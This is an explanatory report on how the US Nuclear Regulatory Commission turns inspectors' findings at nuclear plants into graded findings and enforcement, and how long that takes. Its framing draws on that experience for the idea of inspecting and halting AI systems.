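# How long the US nuclear regulator takes to turn an inspector's finding into enforcement, and what that delay would mean for halting AI

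## Who inspects a US reactor, and what can an inspector's observation lead to?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the US federal agency that regulates civilian nuclear power. It licenses reactors, writes the safety rules and sends inspectors to check that plants follow them. It can fine a company that breaks the rules or order it to shut a reactor down. The company that holds a reactor's operating license, called the licensee, is responsible for running the plant safely, and the NRC's role is to confirm that it does so, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Oversight of Nuclear Power Plants*. The agency sent letters about the 2025 performance of 95 commercial reactors, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*.

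### The inspectors

Since the late 1970s, the NRC has stationed inspectors full time at nuclear power plants. These resident inspectors have offices on the site and usually live nearby. Under the NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), the manual chapter in force since July 2026, a site with one or two reactors gets two residents and a site with three reactors gets three. A resident may stay at one site for at most ten years unless senior managers approve an extension. The NRC discourages residents from social activities that involve plant employees and requires them to tell their managers about any earlier relationship with people who work there.

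Residents spend much of their day observing the plant and reading its records. The routine in the NRC's *Plant Status* (2026) starts in the control room, where the resident looks for alarms, odd readings and equipment in unexpected positions. The resident also checks whether the plant is up against any limit in its technical specifications. This matters for timing because the specifications are license conditions, some of which set how long a reactor may keep running while a piece of safety equipment is out of service. Residents also read the operators' logs several times a week, sit in on the licensee's planning meetings and tour the parts of the plant that matter most to safety. If a single issue takes more than about half an hour of a resident's attention, the resident switches from general observation to a formal inspection procedure.

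Regional inspectors travel to the plants from the NRC's regional offices and specialize in subjects such as fire protection, radiation protection, emergency planning and security. In 2020 the NRC said they carried out 10 to 25 routine inspections per plant each year, but in March 2026 the agency's commissioners voted to scale back the inspection program. Together with changes from 2025 and security changes that are still proposals, this cuts the hours of baseline inspection (the minimum that every plant receives) by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The resident inspectors stay, and their inspections make up for some of the reduction in regional visits.

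An inspector who sees an unsafe practice, or a violation that could lead to an unsafe situation, must tell the licensee's staff immediately. The paperwork comes afterwards. The NRC forbids inspectors to let the problem continue so that they can build a case for a penalty, and they must give the warning even if it might weaken a later case. Inspectors must make every reasonable attempt to prevent the danger, but they do so by alerting the people who run the plant, not by taking over the controls. The NRC has separate guidance on how inspectors should behave in a control room during an event, so that they do not get in the operators' way.

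### The Reactor Oversight Process

That paperwork follows the Reactor Oversight Process (ROP), the NRC's system for inspecting operating power reactors, grading problems and choosing a response. The agency began using it at all operating plants on April 2, 2000. Before then, NRC staff assessed each plant every 12 to 24 months in broad areas such as operations and maintenance, and senior managers kept a separate "Watch List" of plants that worried them. A plant on the list usually shut down for one to two years, which could cost $250 million to $500 million. Many of the people involved thought the choice of plants was subjective and unpredictable, according to the NRC's *Reactor oversight process basis document* (2024). By the late 1990s the public, the industry and Congress were also complaining about the timeliness of NRC decisions, and critics pointed out that regional offices gave similar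 problems different weight.

The NRC tested a replacement, the Reactor Oversight Process (ROP), for six months in 1999 at two sites in each of its four regions. It wanted a process that was more objective, predictable, understandable and "risk-informed", meaning that the response to a problem should depend on its estimated danger. The ROP divides reactor safety into seven cornerstones: initiating events (upsets that could start an accident), mitigating systems (the equipment that brings an upset under control), barrier integrity (the layers that keep radioactive material in), emergency preparedness, public radiation safety, occupational radiation safety, and security. The agency assesses these cornerstones using its inspectors' findings and performance indicators, which are figures that licensees submit every three months.

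One of the founding principles, which matters a good deal for timing, is that penalties should not affect the NRC's assessment of a plant's performance. The NRC counts the problem that led to a fine, but not the fine itself. Assessment and enforcement are therefore separate decisions, even when the same fault leads to both.

### One failed pump and its possible results

Some reactors have an emergency feedwater pump that runs on the plant's own steam, which lets it supply cooling water even if the electricity fails. The pump is almost always idle, so operators test it regularly to learn whether it would work.

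At Indian Point Unit 3 in New York, one of these pumps failed its test on March 3, 2013. Operators began the test procedure at about 04:40 and started the pump at 05:05, with the reactor at about 97% power. The pump did not meet the criteria for a full-flow test, so at 06:17 the plant entered the technical specification condition for an inoperable train of that system, according to the event report from Indian Point Unit 3 (2013). This formal license condition applied about 97 minutes after the test began and did not require a decision from the NRC or an inspector in the room.

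The first possible result is a repair, which the licensee usually has to make whatever else happens. The NRC's *Issue Screening* (2026) requires licensees to correct every violation, including minor ones that inspectors do not normally write up. If a technical specification sets a time limit for the repair and the licensee cannot meet it, the operators must shut the reactor down. The NRC can also issue an order that takes effect immediately, even before anyone has graded the problem.

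The grading itself concerns whether the licensee was at fault and how much the fault mattered. NRC staff first decide whether the failed pump points to a performance deficiency, meaning that the licensee did not meet a requirement or one of its own standards, and could reasonably have foreseen and prevented the failure. A part that broke without warning, despite proper care, would not qualify. A deficiency that is more than minor becomes a finding, and the significance determination process (SDP) gives it a color: Green for very low significance, White for low, Yellow for moderate and Red for high. For a pump, the color depends largely on how much the fault raised the estimated chance of severe damage to the reactor's fuel. If a finding may be White or worse, the agency aims to settle its color within 255 days.

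A final color can change how closely the NRC watches the plant. With a Green finding, the licensee stays under baseline inspection. White, Yellow and Red findings generally bring supplemental inspections, which the agency chooses from a table called the action matrix. Few plants face supplemental inspections. Nuclear Engineering International reported that for 2025 the NRC placed 90 of 95 reactors in the best performance category and the other five in the second.

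Formal enforcement depends on whether the licensee broke a legally binding requirement, since a company can also receive a finding for falling short of a standard it set for itself. For the least serious violations, the NRC records a "non-cited violation" and sends no formal notice of violation. It did this with two Green findings at the Palisades plant in Michigan. Even in that case, the NRC's report, *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (2026), came out on August 31, 2026, 164 days after inspectors finished their work on March 20. For more serious findings, the agency issues a notice of violation. Fines mostly come through a separate process called traditional enforcement, which covers violations that caused actual harm, were willful, or obstructed the agency's work. It rates violations by severity level instead of the colors used in the SDP.

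These decisions can overlap on a single piece of equipment. On March 2, 2026, the NRC issued Dominion Energy a notice of violation with a White finding for failing to properly maintain the steam-driven emergency feedwater pump at its V.C. Summer plant, according to the NRC's *2026 Reactor Actions* (2026). On March 31, with that case closed, the agency wrote to the company about a separate apparent violation, an inadequate maintenance strategy that had left the same pump inoperable. The NRC's preliminary color was again White. The company replied on April 9 that it would send more information before the final decision, according to Dominion Energy South Carolina's *Response to Apparent Violation*.

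The NRC can also issue separate decisions together. *Watts Bar Nuclear Plant, Units 1 and 2*, a single NRC letter about a plant in Tennessee, contained a final White color, a notice of violation and a follow-up to the agency's assessment of the plant. Some of the loudspeakers used to address staff in an emergency did not work. NRC officials had discussed the preliminary color with plant managers on September 25, 2025, and the NRC's *2025 Reactor Actions* (2025) dates the notice of violation to December 15, 81 days later.

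Repair deadlines run independently of the NRC's grading of findings, and this is perhaps clearest when Congress fails to fund the government. Resident inspectors keep inspecting and responding to events, but the NRC does not protect any grading, plant assessment or report writing that needs substantial support from a regional office or headquarters. The deadline for repairing a pump keeps running, even though work on choosing the color of the related finding may have stopped.

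### What "how long" means

How long the NRC takes to deal with a failed pump depends on the start and end points chosen. Here, latency means the time from the identification of a problem to a named regulatory result. After a failed test, repairing the pump may take days, while reaching a final color may take most of a year. Four intervals are worth distinguishing.

| Interval | Starts when | Ends when |
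|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | the fault arises | someone identifies it |
| Time to stop or repair | someone identifies the fault | the equipment works again, or the reactor has stopped |
| Time to grade | someone identifies the fault | the NRC settles the finding's color |
| Time to penalize | someone identifies the fault | the NRC issues a notice of violation or a fine |

The times to repair, grade and penalize run side by side, so it would be a mistake to add them up. (For grading, the NRC has its own official starting day, the identification date, which need not be the day on which the test failed.)

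Before any of this begins, someone has to notice the problem. The time that takes is not strictly part of latency, since nobody has identified anything yet, but it adds to how long the danger lasts. In May 1996, four years before the ROP began, staff at the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire were running a scheduled test of the steam-driven emergency feedwater pump when sparks came out of a seal, and they stopped the pump by hand. The reactor was at full power at the time. The seal failed because workers had installed it incorrectly during a refueling shutdown in November and December 1995. The NRC's *LER No. 443/96-003* lists the pump as unavailable for 3,875 hours, or about 161 days.

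Resident inspectors only partly shorten this interval. The NRC acknowledges that its inspections cover only small samples of what a licensee does, and it has inspectors choose the riskiest items instead of sampling at random. Residents normally cover a site during working hours from Monday to Friday. A forty-hour week is less than a quarter of the hours a reactor runs, and the manual specifies only 50 hours a year of inspection at nights, on weekends and on holidays at each site. Many faults also come to light without an inspector. The NRC classes a failed test like the one at Indian Point as "self-revealed" because the equipment's failure made the problem apparent.

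Fewer inspection hours could lengthen the time it takes to notice a problem. The NRC defends its 2026 cuts by arguing that plants have improved since 2000 and that several heavily inspected areas were producing very few findings. In a September letter, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) questioned whether the agency had adequately evaluated the combined effect of all its current reforms on safety and independent oversight. The revised program has been running only since July, which is too short to settle the disagreement.

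Slow grading of a known fault need not endanger anyone if the licensee has already repaired the pump or stopped the reactor. Otherwise, each day of grading prolongs the danger. Which of these intervals matters for halting a dangerous activity is now a question for AI too, because an inspector at an AI company might find a serious fault in a system that the public is already using and the company keeps changing. The reactor program offers nearly fifty years of experience with on-site inspectors.

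## How does an observation become a colored finding?

An inspector can settle many small problems with a set of written questions. If a finding might be White or worse, a panel of NRC managers must agree on its color, usually after a specialist estimates how much danger the problem added. The licensee can argue its case before the decision is final. The NRC issued 25 revised documents on these steps on April 30, 2026, according to its *Inspection Manual Change Notice ADVANCE SDP* (2026). The central one, *Significance Determination Process* (2026), took effect on May 18.

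### Is the licensee at fault?

An observation is a factual detail, such as an odd gauge reading. If it could affect safety or security and may need more work, the inspector treats it as an "issue of concern". When the same problem turns up in several places, the inspector screens each example separately.

Under the NRC's *Issue Screening Directions* (2026), the inspector first looks for signs that someone broke a rule on purpose and for other violations that belong to traditional enforcement. When traditional enforcement applies, the NRC by default does not also pursue a color. But if the deficiency might be White or worse, the managers who vote on colors decide whether to pursue the color, traditional enforcement or both.

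The inspector then decides whether there is a performance deficiency. When a pump fails, the deficiency is the mistake that led directly to the failure. In the NRC's example, the licensee did not develop an adequate maintenance procedure. The inspector has to name the mistake, but can rely on reasonable judgment without fully investigating root causes. General weaknesses in how the company is organized are too broad to count as deficiencies, although their effects can count.

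The NRC never assigns a color to a failure that the licensee could not have prevented, however important the failed equipment is to safety. It may deal with such a failure in other ways, such as writing a new rule or requiring changes to existing plants.

Sometimes an inspection ends before the inspector has enough information to say whether there is a deficiency. The inspector can then leave an "unresolved item" open until the information arrives. The NRC does not allow this when the inspector has already established a finding and only its significance is in doubt.

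### Minor, Green or possibly worse

The NRC uses different tests for different kinds of deficiency, so the inspector next sorts the problem by subject. The NRC's *Initial Characterization of Performance Deficiencies* (2026) has checklists for deciding which of the seven cornerstones the problem affects and which appendix to use. A broken emergency feedwater pump, for example, falls under the mitigating systems cornerstone. If the reactor was running at the time, the inspector uses the appendix for reactors at power, but most problems that arise during a shutdown have a different appendix. If a problem affects several cornerstones, the inspector and managers have to choose one.

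The inspector then answers the screening questions in that appendix. The deficiency may be classified as Minor or as a Green finding, or it may need further evaluation. Senior reactor analysts, the NRC's risk specialists, help inspectors interpret the questions when necessary.

In 2026 the NRC changed how inspectors decide whether a problem is Minor or Green. Inspectors used to compare the problem with a list of written examples. In that older guidance, the NRC said it wanted reasonably consistent results, not a "completely mechanistic" process. The agency has now replaced the examples, and the general questions that went with them, with new criteria in the appendices for each subject. The NRC said it wanted to reduce personal judgment.

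Consistency between inspectors remained a concern after the ROP began. The NRC's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, audited the consistency of grading in 2016 (report OIG-16-A-21) and of issue screening in 2021 (report OIG-21-A-07). *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, traces the immediate push for the 2026 rewrite to the 2024 ADVANCE Act and a 2025 executive order that directed the NRC to reduce unnecessary burdens in its oversight.

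Some of the new criteria depend on whether equipment still worked. When a licensee's mistake affects a safety system that remains operable and can still do the job the plant's risk model assumes, the rating depends on what the licensee had to do to keep the system working or show that it worked. The deficiency is Minor if this took no repairs, temporary measures, revised procedures or new analysis, and Green if it took any of them. A deficiency is also Green if it weakens protection against earthquakes, floods or severe weather for more than 24 hours but less than 14 days, according to Morgan Lewis.

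Under the older guidance, a deficiency could be more than minor even if the equipment was still operable. The new criteria seem to give more weight to whether equipment still works, so some problems that once became Green findings may no longer be recorded as findings. The new questions should also save time. In the appendix on maintenance risk, for example, the NRC explains that risk calculations can take significant resources, so inspectors now try to screen out Minor deficiencies first.

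The April changes were not meant to affect findings that might be White or worse, and there is little reason to expect them to speed up those cases. Later revisions did change how the agency grades some findings. A "substantial potential for overexposure" of workers to radiation used to be a reason for a finding above Green. In August, the NRC's *Change Notice 26-035* (2026) made it only a sign that a deficiency is more than minor. *Change Notice 26-036* (2026), issued four days later, changed the significance of some findings about radioactive releases and transport.

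Staff can still disagree with a screening result, for example when an inspector thinks a deficiency deserves to be Green but the questions make it Minor. To override the result, staff must hold a review board meeting and then get approval from the director of the Division of Reactor Oversight, the headquarters division in charge of the ROP. This should make regional offices more consistent, but it also means more people must agree on unusual cases.

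### Questions the NRC drops

The documents that define a plant's license and design can be ambiguous, and it may take a lot of work to find out whether the licensee has broken a rule. If the issue would be no worse than Green, the NRC can decide that finding out is not worth the effort. It calls this process Very Low Safety Significance Issue Resolution.

Staff can close an issue this way during an inspection if it meets three conditions. They must have been unable to conclude that the licensee violated a requirement or fell short of its own standard. The issue must have no potential to be worse than Green, or worse than the lowest severity level above minor in traditional enforcement. Resolving it must either require more resources than the issue justifies or seem likely to miss the agency's time goals. To check the second condition, the inspector can use the ordinary screening questions,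 or a senior reactor analyst can estimate an upper limit on the risk. Headquarters staff can also recommend closing an issue that an inspector has referred to them for technical help.

The NRC wants managers to consider this option early. Once the direct inspection work is over, the inspector's branch chief and division managers review open issues every week. They must consider dropping an issue if headquarters staff have spent 16 hours on it, and may consider it much sooner if the inspection was supposed to take only an hour or two. The NRC does not intend the process for cases where its position is clear but the licensee disagrees.

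This frees inspectors to work on larger problems, but the NRC never finds out whether the licensee broke a rule. It also depends on judging how serious an issue could be before anyone has settled what is wrong. If that judgment is wrong, a more serious problem could never be assigned a color.

### What the colors measure

For a pump, the NRC measures significance by the change in core damage frequency (CDF), the estimated yearly chance of severe damage to the reactor's fuel. Analysts estimate the CDF with the fault present and subtract the plant's normal CDF to get the change, written ΔCDF. They can do the same for large early release frequency (LERF), the estimated yearly chance of an accident that releases a large amount of radioactive material before people nearby have time to protect themselves.

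| Color | ΔCDF per year | ΔLERF per year |
|---|---|---|
| Green | up to 10⁻⁶ | up to 10⁻⁷ |
| White | above 10⁻⁶, up to 10⁻⁵ | above 10⁻⁷, up to 10⁻⁶ |
| Yellow | above 10⁻⁵, up to 10⁻⁴ | above 10⁻⁶, up to 10⁻⁵ |
| Red | above 10⁻⁴ | above 10⁻⁵ |

An increase of 10⁻⁶ a year is one extra chance in a million each year, and Red starts at one in ten thousand. The limits for a large early release are ten times stricter at every step. Even a Red finding does not necessarily mean the reactor is unsafe to run. The NRC says a Red finding may involve an unacceptable loss of safety margin, but enough margin may remain to prevent undue risk to the public.

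These figures do not work for every kind of problem. It would be hard to calculate how much the faulty loudspeakers at Watts Bar raised the chance of core damage. For emergency planning, the NRC (2026) relies on qualitative analysis that takes risk into account. Security findings have their own criteria. One purpose of the NRC's *Security Significance Determination Process for Power Reactors* (2026) is to check that a plant can defend itself against the kind of attack it must be prepared for. Cybersecurity has a separate appendix. If none of the usual tools can handle a finding, the NRC can use a general set of qualitative criteria, but managers normally have to approve this.

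### The review board and the risk calculation

If the inspector cannot screen a finding to Green, the regional office usually holds an Inspection Finding Review Board. It can skip this step when experience suggests that a little more work will show the finding to be Green. A senior manager chairs the board and normally acts as the finding's "sponsor", responsible for the case until the NRC settles it. The lead inspector, a senior reactor analyst, two branch chiefs and an enforcement specialist also take part, according to the NRC's *Inspection Finding Review Board* (2023, revised April 2026).

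The board agrees on a precise statement of what the licensee did wrong and plans the work needed to judge how much it mattered, but it does not choose the color. Meeting early helps the case move quickly. But if the board meets before the facts are clear, it may have to change its description of the deficiency, and the analysts may have to redo some work. After the meeting, the chair calls the plant's senior managers to explain the result, the schedule and any information the NRC needs from them.

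A senior reactor analyst then begins the detailed risk evaluation. One of the most important inputs is the exposure time, which is how long the pump was unable to perform the function assumed in the risk model. This can differ from how long the pump was inoperable under the technical specifications. If the analyst knows when the pump failed, the exposure time starts then. If not, the analyst counts half of the time between when the pump was last known to work and when it was found to have failed. The analyst also counts in full any repair time during which the pump could not work.

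An invented example shows how much this can matter. A pump last definitely worked 60 days before operators discovered that it had failed, and it then took 2 days to repair. While the pump was unavailable, it raised the plant's CDF by 6×10⁻⁵ a year. The pump was not out of service for a whole year, so the analyst multiplies this figure by the fraction of the year that the exposure lasted:

ΔCDF = 6×10⁻⁵ × (exposure time in days ÷ 365)

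| When the pump failed | Exposure time | ΔCDF per year | Color |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days before discovery | 4 + 2 = 6 days | about 9.9×10⁻⁷ | Green |
| Unknown | 30 + 2 = 32 days | about 5.3×10⁻⁶ | White |
| Just after it last worked | 60 + 2 = 62 days | about 1.02×10⁻⁵ | Yellow |

All three rows use the same pump, repair and risk model, so the change in failure date alone moves the finding from Green to Yellow. The Yellow result is only just over the threshold, which falls at an exposure time of about 60.8 days, so the finding is Yellow only if the pump failed within roughly 28 hours of the last time it worked.

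Settling a question like this can take weeks, because someone may have to take the pump apart, work out how the damage developed and look through maintenance records. The answer can depend on why the pump failed. If workers had left a part in the wrong position after the last successful test, the pump might have been unable to run for the full 60 days, but if a part had worn down slowly, it might have worked for most of that time. The NRC and the licensee may reasonably interpret the same evidence differently, and the licensee has an obvious interest in concluding that the pump failed later.

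People can also dispute assumptions other than the failure date. Operators might have been able to get the pump running again in an emergency, which would reduce the estimated risk. The analyst would have to consider whether they had the training, equipment and written procedures to do so. The plant might also have had portable backup equipment. If the main danger came from fires, floods or earthquakes, the analyst would have to consider whether the existing risk models were good enough.

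The NRC gives its analysts some freedom in how they answer these questions. They have a handbook of standard methods, but the NRC's *Significance and Enforcement Review Panel (SERP) Process* (2026) acknowledges that findings vary widely and that "skill of the craft" is often necessary. To keep results consistent, another qualified analyst reviews the evaluation and should have at least five working days to do so. The reviewer considers whether the main assumptions are reasonable, whether others would be equally valid, and how the result compares with similar past cases. In the invented example, a good reviewer would check how strong the evidence for the failure date was, because moving it by a day or two could change the color.

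### The panel that chooses the color

The NRC cannot officially make a finding White, Yellow or Red until its Significance and Enforcement Review Panel has considered it. The panel has four voting members: the sponsor, a manager from the Division of Reactor Oversight, a technical manager from headquarters and a manager from the Office of Enforcement. For a finding about a pump, the technical manager comes from the Division of Risk Assessment. The color and any enforcement action are separate decisions, but all four members vote on both.

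The members do not have to be unanimous, but everyone must be able to accept the result. The manager from the Division of Reactor Oversight decides whether they all can. If not, each member writes a one-page explanation of the disagreement and the panel meets again, typically within two weeks. If the second meeting also fails, the case goes to more senior managers and can eventually reach the heads of the offices involved and the regional administrator. An argument over the pump's failure date could go through all these stages before the licensee received a preliminary color.

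If the proposed color is White and the case is not complicated or unprecedented, the sponsor can ask the panel's four members to agree by email. All four must accept this way of deciding, as well as the proposed color and violation. The NRC does not allow email decisions for Yellow or Red findings. For a technically complex case, such as one involving natural hazards, the panel may hold an extra meeting before the risk evaluation to approve the method, staff and schedule.

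If the panel decides that the finding is Green, that decision is final. Otherwise it gives the finding a preliminary color. When important information is missing and could move the result across several thresholds, the panel can call the finding "greater than Green" without choosing between White, Yellow and Red. This lets the NRC write to the licensee without waiting for every answer, and the letter must identify the information the NRC still needs.

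### The licensee's reply

In 2026 the NRC added a shortcut called the "choice call". If the agency needs no more information, the sponsor can phone the licensee before preparing a preliminary letter. If the licensee says it has nothing to add, the NRC goes straight to the final decision. If the licensee wants to respond, the agency sends the preliminary letter as usual.

The letter has to explain the preliminary color in enough detail for the licensee to see what evidence might change it. The licensee can ask for a meeting called a regulatory conference, reply in writing, or do neither. Dominion chose to send more information about the pump at V.C. Summer.

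Until the preliminary result is public, NRC analysts and plant staff can talk informally about the risk calculation. After that, the licensee has to submit new information in writing for the official record or present it at the conference. The public can usually watch and record these conferences but cannot take part. Conferences on security findings are closed.

At the conference, NRC staff explain their assumptions and the licensee says where it disagrees. In the pump example, the licensee might present new evidence that the pump was still working four days before operators found the fault. If the NRC accepted that, a White finding would become Green. After the conference, NRC staff meet privately to decide whether they need anything else, and may ask the licensee more questions.

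The licensee cannot keep a case open indefinitely by promising more analysis. The NRC decides using the "best available information", meaning information that is relevant and ready to use at the time of the review. If the licensee does not provide what the agency asked for within a reasonable period, the panel can decide without it.

### The final letter and appeal

NRC staff consider whether information from the licensee should change the result. The panel must approve any change from a preliminary White finding to Yellow, or the reverse. It must also meet before a finding that was only "greater than Green" can become White, Yellow or Red. If the licensee does not contest a preliminary color and the staff propose no changes, the color becomes final without another meeting.

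The NRC announces its decision in a final significance determination letter, which also includes any notice of violation. If the agency rejected arguments the licensee made at a conference, it explains why in the letter. Headquarters must agree to the letter for a Yellow or Red finding, and the panel decides case by case whether a White finding needs the same review.

A licensee that still disagrees can appeal the final color if its case meets the NRC's conditions for an appeal, but it loses this right if it turned down the chance to reply in writing or attend a conference. A licensee that might want to appeal therefore has good reason to contest the preliminary color, even though this delays the NRC's decision.

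## How long does it take to settle a finding's color?

The NRC aims to settle the color of a potentially greater-than-Green finding within 255 days (about 8.4 months). Judging by its own ratings, the agency missed this goal more than once in every year from 2020 to 2023, and no more than once a year in 2024 and 2025. The 255 days start when someone identifies the problem, so they exclude any time the fault existed before then.

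### How the NRC divides the time

The NRC's December 2023 guidance splits the 255 days into three parts. Inspectors have 120 days to work out what the licensee did wrong and hold a final exit meeting, where they present their conclusions to the plant's managers. Staff then have 45 days to issue the inspection report or preliminary letter. That leaves 90 days to hear from the licensee, finish the evaluation and issue the final color. The NRC revised this guidance in April 2026, so the split may have changed.

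| Step | Time allowed | Total so far | Date, if a pump fails its test on January 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final exit meeting | 120 days (about 17 weeks) | 120 days (3.9 months) | May 1 |
| Report or preliminary letter | 45 days (about 6 weeks) | 165 days (5.4 months) | June 15 |
| Final color | 90 days (about 13 weeks) | 255 days (8.4 months) | September 13 |

The inspection takes almost half of the time. The licensee may not see a preliminary color in writing until more than five months after the pump failed. The new "choice call" could save some of the remaining time when a licensee has nothing to add.

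Only the final date counts toward the NRC's performance rating. The dates at 120 and 165 days are interim goals, so a case can miss them and still finish on time. When the review board first meets, staff have to say whether they expect the case to miss any of the dates, and why. The NRC wants them to raise these concerns early, even if the case may still meet its dates.

### What starts and stops the clock

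According to the NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Metrics and Data Trending* (2023), the clock can start when the NRC brings the issue to the licensee's attention or when the deficiency becomes apparent on its own, as when a pump fails a test. It can also start when the licensee records the resulting condition in its corrective action program, which it uses to track and fix problems.

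A failed test gives an obvious date to start counting from, but a slower problem may not. Suppose a mechanic records an oil leak on February 1, and an inspector reads the entry and raises it with managers on March 15. The NRC's definition does not rank the three possible dates. Counting from February 1 would leave staff 42 fewer days than counting from March 15, a difference of about a third of the time allowed for the inspection.

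Since July 2023, the NRC has not counted time toward its goal when a regulatory reason outside the ROP stops staff from continuing with a case. If a separate investigation held up a case for 100 days, the licensee and the public could wait 355 days for the color and the case would still meet the goal. The agency's annual report should disclose each pause and its length.

The 255 days end when the NRC issues the final color, so they do not include any appeal or supplemental inspection, which comes later.

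The most important omission is the time before anyone notices the fault. At Seabrook in 1996, a badly installed seal left the emergency feedwater pump unavailable for about 161 days. If the NRC took the full 255 days to grade a similar fault today, it would issue the final color roughly 416 days after the pump became unavailable. The risk analyst would count the 161 days as exposure time, which could lead to a more serious color, but the agency would still record the case as on time.

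### How often the NRC meets the goal

The NRC also rates its own timeliness by color, using a scale unrelated to the one for findings. It rates a year green if at most one finding missed the goal, yellow if two or three did, and red if four or more did.

In 2020 the NRC issued four final decisions on potentially greater-than-Green findings, and three were late, according to its *Calendar Year 2020 Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Metric Overview and Report*. The 2022 edition reports that three of nine decisions were late that year, all three at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and that the rating for 2021 was yellow. In 2023, three of 17 decisions were late, according to that year's edition.

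David Aird, who heads the NRC's Reactor Assessment Branch, reported the ratings for the next two years in two memos. In 2024, 16 of the agency's 17 performance ratings were green, and the exception was resident inspector staffing (Aird 2025, *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2024*). The 2025 results were worse overall, with five ratings that were not green, but the rating for grading time was not one of them (Aird 2026, *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025*).

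| Year | Final decisions | Late decisions | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4 | 3 | yellow |
| 2021 | – | 2 or 3 | yellow |
| 2022 | 9 | 3 | yellow |
| 2023 | 17 | 3 | yellow |
| 2024 | – | 0 or 1 | green |
| 2025 | – | 0 or 1 | green |

(For 2021, 2024 and 2025, the number of late decisions is an inference from the rating, using the 2023 thresholds.)

The NRC was late in 75% of cases in 2020, 33% in 2022 and 18% in 2023, but it got a yellow rating each time because the thresholds depend on the number of late findings, not the proportion. If the fourth decision in 2020 had also been late, the rating would have been red.

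These are very small numbers, and one difficult case can change a year's rating. Most findings never enter this count, because inspectors screen them to Green. In 2020 the agency issued about 248 Green findings and finalized four greater-than-Green ones, according to the NRC's *Calendar Year 2020 Reactor Oversight Process Program Area Evaluations*. The NRC's *Calendar Year 2022 Reactor Oversight Process Program Area Evaluations* gives 376 and seven for 2022. (The nine decisions that the agency timed in 2022 include findings that it had told licensees might be worse than Green, whatever color they finally received, so two of the nine seem to have ended up Green.)

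It is also hard to tell from the ratings how long a typical case takes. The reports for 2020, 2022 and 2023 list the late cases but not how many days each one took. A decision on day 256 counts the same as one on day 500. The NRC counts only the decisions it issued during the year, so a case that is already overdue in December does not affect the rating until the agency closes it.

A longer view makes the earlier record look worse. In 2022 NRC staff reviewed 17 potentially greater-than-Green findings that had entered the grading process since the start of 2018. Eleven of them, or 65%, had taken more than 255 days. The review left out several findings from late 2022, all of which were on time, so the true share was probably somewhat lower. (These are not the same 17 findings as the ones the NRC counted in 2023.)

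The record has clearly improved since then, but some of the improvement could come from the rule that lets the NRC pause the clock. In 2020, two of the three late findings missed the goal mainly because of reviews by other NRC offices, outside the ROP. If the agency had been able to subtract that time, it might have had only one late finding and a green rating. The rule probably does not explain the better result in 2023, since the NRC mentions no pauses in its account of that year's grading times. The rule's effect in 2024 and 2025 is harder to judge, because the ratings alone do not show how many findings there were or whether the NRC paused the clock for any of them.

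The 2025 result is still notable because the government shutdown late that year disrupted much of the NRC's other work. Aird blames the shutdown for a red rating on issuing inspection reports, which under the 2023 thresholds means more than 20 reports were late.

### Why cases run late

The 2022 review listed five contributing causes of delay but did not find a single common cause. The five were: extra time spent defining the performance deficiency, investigations outside the grading process, types of problems the NRC had not graded before, disagreements about how to read the flowcharts used for some findings, and time spent reviewing additional information from licensees.

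Defining the deficiency can be slow because the licensee may hold the evidence. This happened with a finding at Browns Ferry, a plant in Alabama, that the NRC settled late in 2023. Staff asked early for evidence about the cause, but the licensee was slow to provide it. Without good information, inspectors could not identify a suitable deficiency in time.

The finding at V.C. Summer in the same year was late for a different reason. The issue had no clear performance deficiency before January 10, 2023. After that, according to the NRC, unforeseen circumstances kept several acting senior resident inspectors from doing the review the case needed. The team could say what the licensee had done wrong only after a significant technical review. The agency concluded that the two cases shared no underlying cause and recommended no further action.

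Flowcharts can be slow to use, even though staff only have to answer a series of questions rather than calculate risk. The review found that staff could take a long time to agree on what the questions meant. One of the late findings in 2020 also needed extensive internal discussion, although the NRC did not say what about.

The review does not separately list difficult risk modeling or a shortage of risk analysts as causes of delay, but both are plausible and may contribute to some of the causes it does list. New evidence from a licensee can force an analyst to redo a calculation, and an unfamiliar problem may need a new method. But faster risk models would probably not have helped much at Browns Ferry or V.C. Summer, where inspectors were still trying to establish what the licensee had done wrong.

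The review made five recommendations, and one of them was to pause the clock. This changes how the NRC measures time, but does nothing to make a decision arrive sooner. The other four could speed up the work:

- make clear that the NRC's process for managing unresolved findings applies to all seven cornerstones
- ask for more about timing on the forms for the review board and the panel
- mark cases that are at risk of running late in the agency's internal tracking system
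- remind staff to decide using the best available information at each stage

The NRC carried out most of these recommendations in 2023 and planned to finish the rest in 2024. The recommendations are mostly ways to notice a late case sooner, and they do not give inspectors a new way to get evidence from a slow licensee.

### Speed against accuracy

The main argument for speed is that the NRC's wider response to a plant depends on the final color. If a failed pump is a sign of deeper maintenance problems, the plant could spend more than eight months under routine inspection before the NRC decides it needs closer attention. The public also has to wait to learn how serious the agency thought the problem was.

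But a quick decision can get the color wrong. In the invented pump example, a day or two's difference in the failure date separated Yellow from White. If the NRC chose a color before anyone had taken the pump apart, it might send inspectors to a plant that did not need them, or give too little attention to one that did. Choosing that early would also give the licensee a better case for an appeal.

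The NRC tries to measure quality as well as speed. Each year, it audits the same potentially greater-than-Green findings to check whether an independent reader could follow the documents and conclude that the color was reasonably justified. The audit covering 2022 found no discrepancies in the seven findings it reviewed, and the agency also rated itself green on this measure in 2020 and 2023. These results offer some reassurance that staff were not rushing decisions in 2023, when they met the time goal in 14 of 17 cases. But the audit does not test whether the NRC could have reached the same color two months earlier, so it cannot show how much accuracy the agency gains by taking longer.

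The NRC's main compromise between the two aims is its rule about using the best available information, but the rule works less well early in a case. An analyst can estimate risk even when the failure date is uncertain, but an inspector cannot grade a deficiency without knowing what the licensee did wrong. Inspectors had this problem at Browns Ferry, and stricter deadlines for the panel would not have solved it.

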